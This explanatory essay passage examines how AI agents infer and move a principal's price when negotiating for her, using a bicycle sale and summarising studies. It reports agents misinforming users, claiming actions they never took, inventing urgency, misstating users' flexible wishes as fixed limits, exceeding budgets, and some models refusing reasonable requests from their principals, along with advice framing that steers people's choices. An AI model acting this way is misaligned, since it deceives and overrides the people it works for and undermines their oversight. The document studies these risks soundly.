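The guests' figures come from one study at one hotel and aren't the right answer for any particular traveller. But the three models would spend a stranger's money very differently, and all three would pay much more than the guests would for the club and much less for the view.

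Some of these values come from the prompt's wording. Removing the description of the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails cut the value of club access by about half. Adding a sentence or two about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. A buyer's agent with this weakness would pay more for a bicycle with a longer advertisement. Swapping the order of the rooms also lowered Llama's value for the view from HK$511 to HK$193 and raised GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365.

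Information about the user also changed the values, sometimes greatly. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's implied value for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room, which means that price had almost no effect on its choices. When the user was a student on a tight budget, it always chose the cheaper room, whatever the other one offered.

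Past choices had a similar effect. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of club access implied by the models' choices was 6 to 10 times higher than before. This is a practical case of the identification problem, because three expensive bookings could come from a user who loves comfort, one whose employer paid, or one who was travelling with her parents. In their later choices, the models treated the bookings as evidence of a general willingness to spend.

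In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked six models whether to accept money on a user's behalf in return for some discomfort. They defined the price of a discomfort as the sum at which the model accepts half the time. The price of waiting an extra hour before an appointment ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, the price was €1.07 for Llama 3.3 70B and €148.74 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral 8x22B refused even €1,000.

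The bicycle agent could easily face such a decision. One buyer might offer $70 now, and another $75 if the owner waits at home for an hour. An agent that valued her hour at €0.20 would accept the $75, and one that valued it at €11.09 would accept the $70. The owner gave no instruction about her time and may never learn that the agent assigned it a value.

Here too, the figures changed with details that shouldn't matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for the hour fell to €6.74 when the user wrote in the first person and rose to €29.99 when the prompt was in Dutch. Llama 3.3 70B's price was €0.96 in English, but it turned down €1,000 in Chinese. Most models also sometimes turned down free money, and some rejected €1,000 for no wait. Asking the models to reason first reduced this last problem but made their decisions noisier.

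### Do newer or larger models differ?

Newer and larger models are more coherent, which makes their values easier to measure but not necessarily closer to the user's. Reusens and colleagues got no usable estimates from four smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B, which always chose the first room. Of the three larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent when the researchers rephrased the prompts. Its values for club access and cancellation were also the closest to those of human guests, but it reacted most extremely to the business traveller. In the gambling experiment, newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 usually took the option with the higher expected value, while the older GPT-4o mini took favourable gambles only about half the time.

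Studies agree less on whether newer and more capable models behave more like people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs, which covered facts and probabilities. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On the ten belief questions, newer models tended to give more correct answers, with Gemini 1.0 Pro getting two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Malberg and colleagues, however, found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or ability. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Marks and Vollberg found weak loss aversion in newer models, which doesn't suggest that models are steadily moving towards human preferences.

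Studies of how purchase prices affect language models have found opposite results. People tend to sell investments that have risen since they bought them and keep those that have fallen. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested did the opposite on average. But in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), fourteen newer models traded in simulated stock markets and showed the same pattern as people. The models may have changed, or trading over 20 rounds may produce different behaviour from answering a questionnaire. If the human-like pattern carries over to second-hand goods, an agent that knows the owner paid $150 for her bicycle may hold out for too much.

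None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the specific numbers will date quickly. A better model would still need a source for the owner's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to a learner that knows her behaviour perfectly, so greater intelligence would not overcome it.

### What the agent may infer

An agent can still predict what someone will do despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result. An owner who refused $70 on Monday will almost certainly refuse $65 on Tuesday if nothing else has changed, whatever her reasons. Her past selling prices are also a reasonable guide to her next one, since Chapman and colleagues found that such prices are fairly stable. The agent can use these predictions to avoid bothering her with hopeless offers. It can also assume that she prefers the higher of two otherwise identical offers.

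The agent cannot safely infer what would be good for her from what she would do, or how she would act in one role from how she acts in another. Her refusals as a seller don't reveal her choice price of $60, and they reveal little about what she would pay for her next bicycle. If the agent uses a λ of 2 because that is typical of people, it is assuming that she is typical, even if the figure comes from good research. It is inventing a preference for her if it lets the language model decide what her hour is worth.

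A developer can catch some of these invented prices by changing things that don't matter to the owner, such as the order of the offers, the length of the advertisement or the language of the prompt. If such a change moves the agent's price for an hour of her time from €11 to €30, that price can't have come from her. But a stable price isn't necessarily hers either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fairly consistent answers to rephrased questions about a traveller it knew nothing about.

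The agent could also record where each number came from. The owner could then check entries such as "minimum $90, stated by the owner" and "similar bicycles sell for $75, from recent advertisements." She could also correct "one hour of waiting, $5, assumed," which she couldn't do if the model used the figure without recording it.

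## How offers, reports and advice move the principal's price

The owner's price can also change while her agent is bargaining. Each offer she hears about may change what she compares the next one to, so the $90 price she gave in an interview last week may be out of date by the time a buyer offers $70. Her agent is partly responsible for these changes, because it decides which offers to pass on and how to describe them.

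### When an offer starts to feel like a possession

Gimpel argues in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* that an offer changes the preferences of the negotiator who receives it. In standard bargaining theory, she would only learn something about the other side. Gimpel's view is that once she has seen an offer, she begins to feel entitled to its terms although nobody has agreed to anything, an effect he calls a virtual endowment. Her reference point moves towards the offer on each issue separately, so a later proposal that is worse on one issue feels like a loss there, even if it is better on another.

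Suppose the bicycle's owner has decided to sell, and the buyer has a pair of lights that she would like for her next bicycle. The lights are worth $10 to her. Three offers follow:

1. The buyer offers $70 and the lights.
2. The owner's agent asks for $72 and the lights.
3. The buyer offers $83 without the lights.

Before the bargaining, she would count both the money and the lights as gains, so she would prefer the larger total. After the first offer, her reference point includes $70 and the lights. With η = 1 and λ = 2 as before, she would gain $13 from the third offer but lose the lights. The loss counts double, so the offer is worth 83 + 13 − 20 = 76 to her.

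| Offer | Value before the bargaining | Value once she counts on $70 and the lights |
|---|---|---|
| $70 and the lights | 80 | 80 |
| $72 and the lights | 82 | 84 |
| $83 without the lights | 83 | 76 |

The buyer's last offer was better than what she had asked for under her original values, but she now ranks it below the other two. She would originally have given up the lights for another $10 but now wants $15. An agent that relied on last week's interview would accept the $83 and disappoint her.

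A complete shift after one offer is the extreme case, and Gimpel expects reference points to move more gradually. The model also works differently when price is the only issue. If the buyer offers $80 and then drops to $70 because he noticed the worn tyres, the owner may feel the missing $10 as a loss, but refusing wouldn't prevent that. She will turn down the $70 only if she hopes to get the $80 back or thinks the drop is unfair.

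Gimpel tested the idea in April 2005 on students at the University of Karlsruhe, who negotiated a rental contract with a program that played the landlord. They bargained over the rent, a lift and a balcony. The program included a lift in every offer to one group and in no offer to another. It did the same with the balcony for two more groups. A second landlord then offered all the groups the same contract, and the students stated what change in rent would make up for losing the lift or the balcony.

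Students who had always seen a lift in the offers wanted 2.6 times as much to give it up as students who had never seen one. For the balcony, the ratio was 8. Both differences were statistically significant, but there were only 42 usable sessions, and the balcony groups had seven and eight students. The students' answers also had no effect on what they earned. Some may have concluded from the offers that flats of this kind normally have a lift, which would be a change in belief rather than attachment to the lift.

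Records from Inspire, an online negotiation system, suggest that something similar happens outside this experiment. Judged by the preferences users had stated beforehand, 60.2% of their agreements could have been improved for one side without hurting the other. When the system proposed such improvements, only 20.8% of negotiators were willing to accept them. Gimpel thinks their preferences may have shifted during the bargaining, but concedes that they may just have been unwilling to reopen a finished deal or admit that they could have done better. In either case, an agent should check what its principal wants now before proposing an improvement late in a negotiation.

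### Two accurate reports of one offer

The agent's own messages can also move the reference point. When the $70 offer arrives, the agent could accurately write either "I have a buyer at $70" or "You would be giving it up for $20 less than you asked."

The first message presents the sale as nearly done. If the owner starts to think of the $70 as hers and the bicycle as gone, she will accept, like an owner who had expected to sell from the start. The second message leaves her thinking of the bicycle as hers, so $70 still looks like a bad deal. It also draws her attention to a $20 shortfall that she can avoid by refusing.

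The first message only has to persuade her partly. If her reference point is a mixture of keeping the bicycle and selling it for $70, she accepts once the sale has a weight of about 31%. But a single message may not move her even that far. In Heffetz's experiments, telling people the odds had little effect until they had absorbed the odds. An agent that sends a week of hopeful updates about an interested buyer would probably influence her more than one that sends a single well-worded message.

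### How agents behave when the user is there

An owner who follows the bargaining also changes how her agent bargains. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without a user in seven negotiation games, including a bicycle sale, using eight models and 11,200 runs. In half the runs, both agents had a written description of their users' preferences and bargained alone. In the other half, one agent had to learn its user's preferences by talking to the user privately. It could consult the user at any time and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another language model played the user.

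The side with a user present earned 13.7% more on average, and 12.4% more in the bicycle sale. Its agent conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. It did not earn significantly more in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods, perhaps because firmness helps less when both sides can gain from a clever exchange.

Agents also treated their users worse than the higher earnings suggest. In 14.3% of runs, an agent misinformed its user about the negotiation, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. For example, one agent urged its user to accept a deal because the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Pan and colleagues also tested users who took less part:

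| User's involvement | Change in earnings | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Takes part in the first conversation only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

The extra earnings therefore came from what users told their agents, but much of the misconduct occurred even when users told them nothing useful. The misconduct also didn't help the agents earn more, since its correlation with earnings was close to zero.

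The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another GPT-5.6 model judged the transcripts and may have favoured its own family. The simulated users had fixed preferences, so a false report could lead them to accept a poor deal but couldn't change what the goods were worth to them. It could do both to the bicycle's owner, who may lower her minimum if her agent wrongly tells her that $70 is the buyer's final offer.

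Agents also misrepresented users' wishes to the other side. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of runs with a user, compared with 3% without one. One user had called a figure a strong target and "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. If the owner says she'd like $90 but might take less, an agent that does this could drive away the buyer with $70 before she can consider his offer.

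### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. The experimenters set a private value for each player's chips. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could choose on each turn whether to use it. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

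When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. But only the delegate seemed to help. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the greatest possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Groups with the adviser or the coach did about as well as those without AI.

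The researchers think people filtered out the AI's better ideas. In games with the adviser, accepted trades that began as AI proposals created about 20% more value than trades players devised themselves, but players often changed or ignored the recommendations in favour of cautious swaps that looked even. Time pressure may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took about ten of them to produce its advice.

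The experimenters could call these changes costly because they had set the value of every chip. The bicycle has no such set value, so an owner who overrides a recommendation to sell may be making the same mistake as the chip traders, or she may be revealing that she likes the bicycle more than her agent had accounted for. The study supports delegation when the agent has accurate information about a good's value, but provides little evidence about other cases.

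### Agents that mishandle limits

However the owner arrives at her limit, it protects her only if the agent keeps to it. The models in TERMS-Bench almost always kept to theirs, but they had only one number to respect in a simple game over price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues let agents bargain with each other in consumer markets in 2025, some agents exceeded their budgets or made unreasonable deals.

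Cosentino and colleagues had two agents negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered. In 123 sales of the same type of car, the final price was only weakly related to the weight either agent gave to price, but strongly related to the first price proposed. The researchers didn't set the opening prices at random, so they can't be sure that the first price caused the final one. Still, if an owner tells her agent that a quick sale matters more to her than the price, the agent's opening price may affect the result more than her instruction does.

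When the seller's agent learned what the buyer wanted, the buyer did better and the seller did, if anything, slightly worse, because the seller's agent tended to concede those things without getting much in return. Making both agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. Most of these results come from one model, Qwen3-235B, though the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

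A mandate can also contain a limit and a wish that are close together. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) give the example of a car seller who asks $15,000, would accept a minimum of $12,000 and will walk away below $11,500. She tells her agent to keep her minimum secret. The agent tells the buyer about the $12,000, then agrees to $11,500 when he threatens to leave. Li and Shi count that agreement as giving in to pressure and breaking her limit, but an agent that checked only the walk-away price would find the sale acceptable.

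The bicycle's owner might similarly say that she won't go below $60 but would be unhappy with anything under $90. The agent learns more from these two prices than from one, but she will get a worse result if it treats $60 as acceptable from the start. She needs to say how it should handle offers between the two, for example that it must keep looking for a week before it considers less than $90.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on situations of this kind. Nine failed their principals in fewer than 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, including some from the principals. Li and Shi then gave the models a set of rules, including one that required public offers to stay strictly inside a private limit. Overall, the rules made no clear difference to the nine better models and made the three that refused too much slightly worse.

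Training can create a similar conflict. According to Li and Shi, Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but negotiated worse deals. The bicycle owner's agent needs to be tough with the buyer and honest with the owner, and it may be hard to train both qualities together.

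### Can the owner consent to a correction?

An agent could ask the owner's permission to correct her price. It might explain that owners often ask for more than a thing turns out to be worth to them, and recommend a minimum of $60. If she agrees, the agent hasn't overruled her, but its recommendation also frames her decision, and her agreement may depend on that framing.

A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how strong this influence can be. Fifty analysts worked with an AI agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They faced four decisions about method on which experts could reasonably differ. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For each decision, a coin toss secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent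 made the best honest case for that option. The analysts then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the coin toss changed the chance of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. So in at least 72 of every 100 decisions, the opposite toss would have led to the opposite choice. If owners responded to advice about prices in the same way, 86% would accept a lower minimum when the agent recommended it and 14% when the agent recommended against it, so an owner's acceptance would mostly reflect her agent's advice.

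The owner might not notice this. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. So asking the owner whether she really agrees would be a poor check.

An agent may have less influence over the owner's price for her bicycle than it had over the analysts. They knew the methods but were new to the subject, and the agent usually spoke before they had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The owner knows her bicycle and has already named $90. But when the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a position, 60% of them switched.

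The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the agent's leanings on the four decisions about method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An owner may likewise resist a suggestion to lower her minimum to $60 but still get there in small steps. Her agent could persuade her of three claims in turn, each of which might be reasonable: that a certain set of advertisements is the right comparison, that few buyers are looking at this time of year, and that her bicycle's scratches matter.

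The researchers had told the agent to take sides, and a commercial agent might not do so as consistently. But an agent can favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that in a check without assigned sides, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Consent can still count when the advice behind it was framed. People authorize surgeons and lawyers after hearing framed advice, and the authorization counts if they understood what they were agreeing to and could easily have refused. An owner can likewise authorize a sale at $70 if she knows that she set a minimum of $90, that the agent proposes $60 and why, and that she can keep the $90 without giving a reason. Her consent gives the agent permission, but it doesn't show that $60 is closer to what she wants, so the agent shouldn't treat it as evidence that its corrections are accurate.

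A developer could measure the difference by copying the trial's design. The agent would recommend the lower minimum to a random half of owners and argue for the stated price to the other half. If nearly everyone in both groups followed the advice, their consent would mainly reflect the agent's opinion, and the developer would have to justify the correction another way.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

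One safeguard is to show the owner both frames. The agent could write that the buyer offers $70, that this is $20 below her minimum, and that she can have either the bicycle or $70. This takes little effort and makes it harder to steer her with a single phrase. The agent would need to do it without being asked. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. According to KIberblick, the researchers suggest that agents make the best case for each option or ask for the person's view before giving their own, but the trial tested neither suggestion.

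Researchers have tested limits agreed in advance far more, but mainly to see whether agents obey them. An advance limit helps because the owner sets it before any offer has shifted her reference point, but it also preserves the effect of whatever wording she saw when she set it. She could agree to a rule for corrections at the same time, for instance that the agent may go below $90 if it finds the same model on sale nearby for less. The agent could then act on a fact she has already accepted as relevant, without having to persuade her during the negotiation.

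Vetoes have had contrasting results in experiments. Most of Arlen and Tontrup's subjects let their agent's swap stand, whereas players in *Choose Your Agent* often changed or ignored the adviser's recommendations. One likely reason is that the swap went through unless Arlen and Tontrup's subjects stopped it, while the players had to act to make a trade. *Choose Your Agent* proposes combining a delegate with a short period in which the user can cancel, but didn't test this. Silence seems too weak a form of agreement to a sale below the owner's stated price, so the agent should wait for explicit approval.

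Even an owner's explicit consent depends on what the agent has told her. In Pan and colleagues' games, every deal with a user needed that user's consent, yet agents misreported the negotiation in 13% of the runs with a user. A veto works much better if the owner can read the buyer's actual messages.

The remaining safeguard is a record of every departure from the stated price. An entry might read "minimum $90, sold for $70, same model on sale nearby for $65, approved by the owner on Tuesday." None of these experiments tested such a record, but an owner probably needs more than her memory to see how much her agent influenced her. The analysts in the trial remembered most of their decisions accurately and still left the agent out of their explanations. The agent shouldn't write the record alone, because agents in Pan and colleagues' games sometimes claimed to have sent offers that they hadn't.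 The marketplace's software could copy the offers and approvals directly from the negotiation.

With such records, a developer could also ask owners a month after the sale whether they were glad to have sold. Gimpel suggests a similar delay before proposing improvements to a finished deal, because the preferences people had before bargaining may return. If most owners who sold below their stated price wanted their bicycles back, that would be good evidence that the agent's corrections were wrong.
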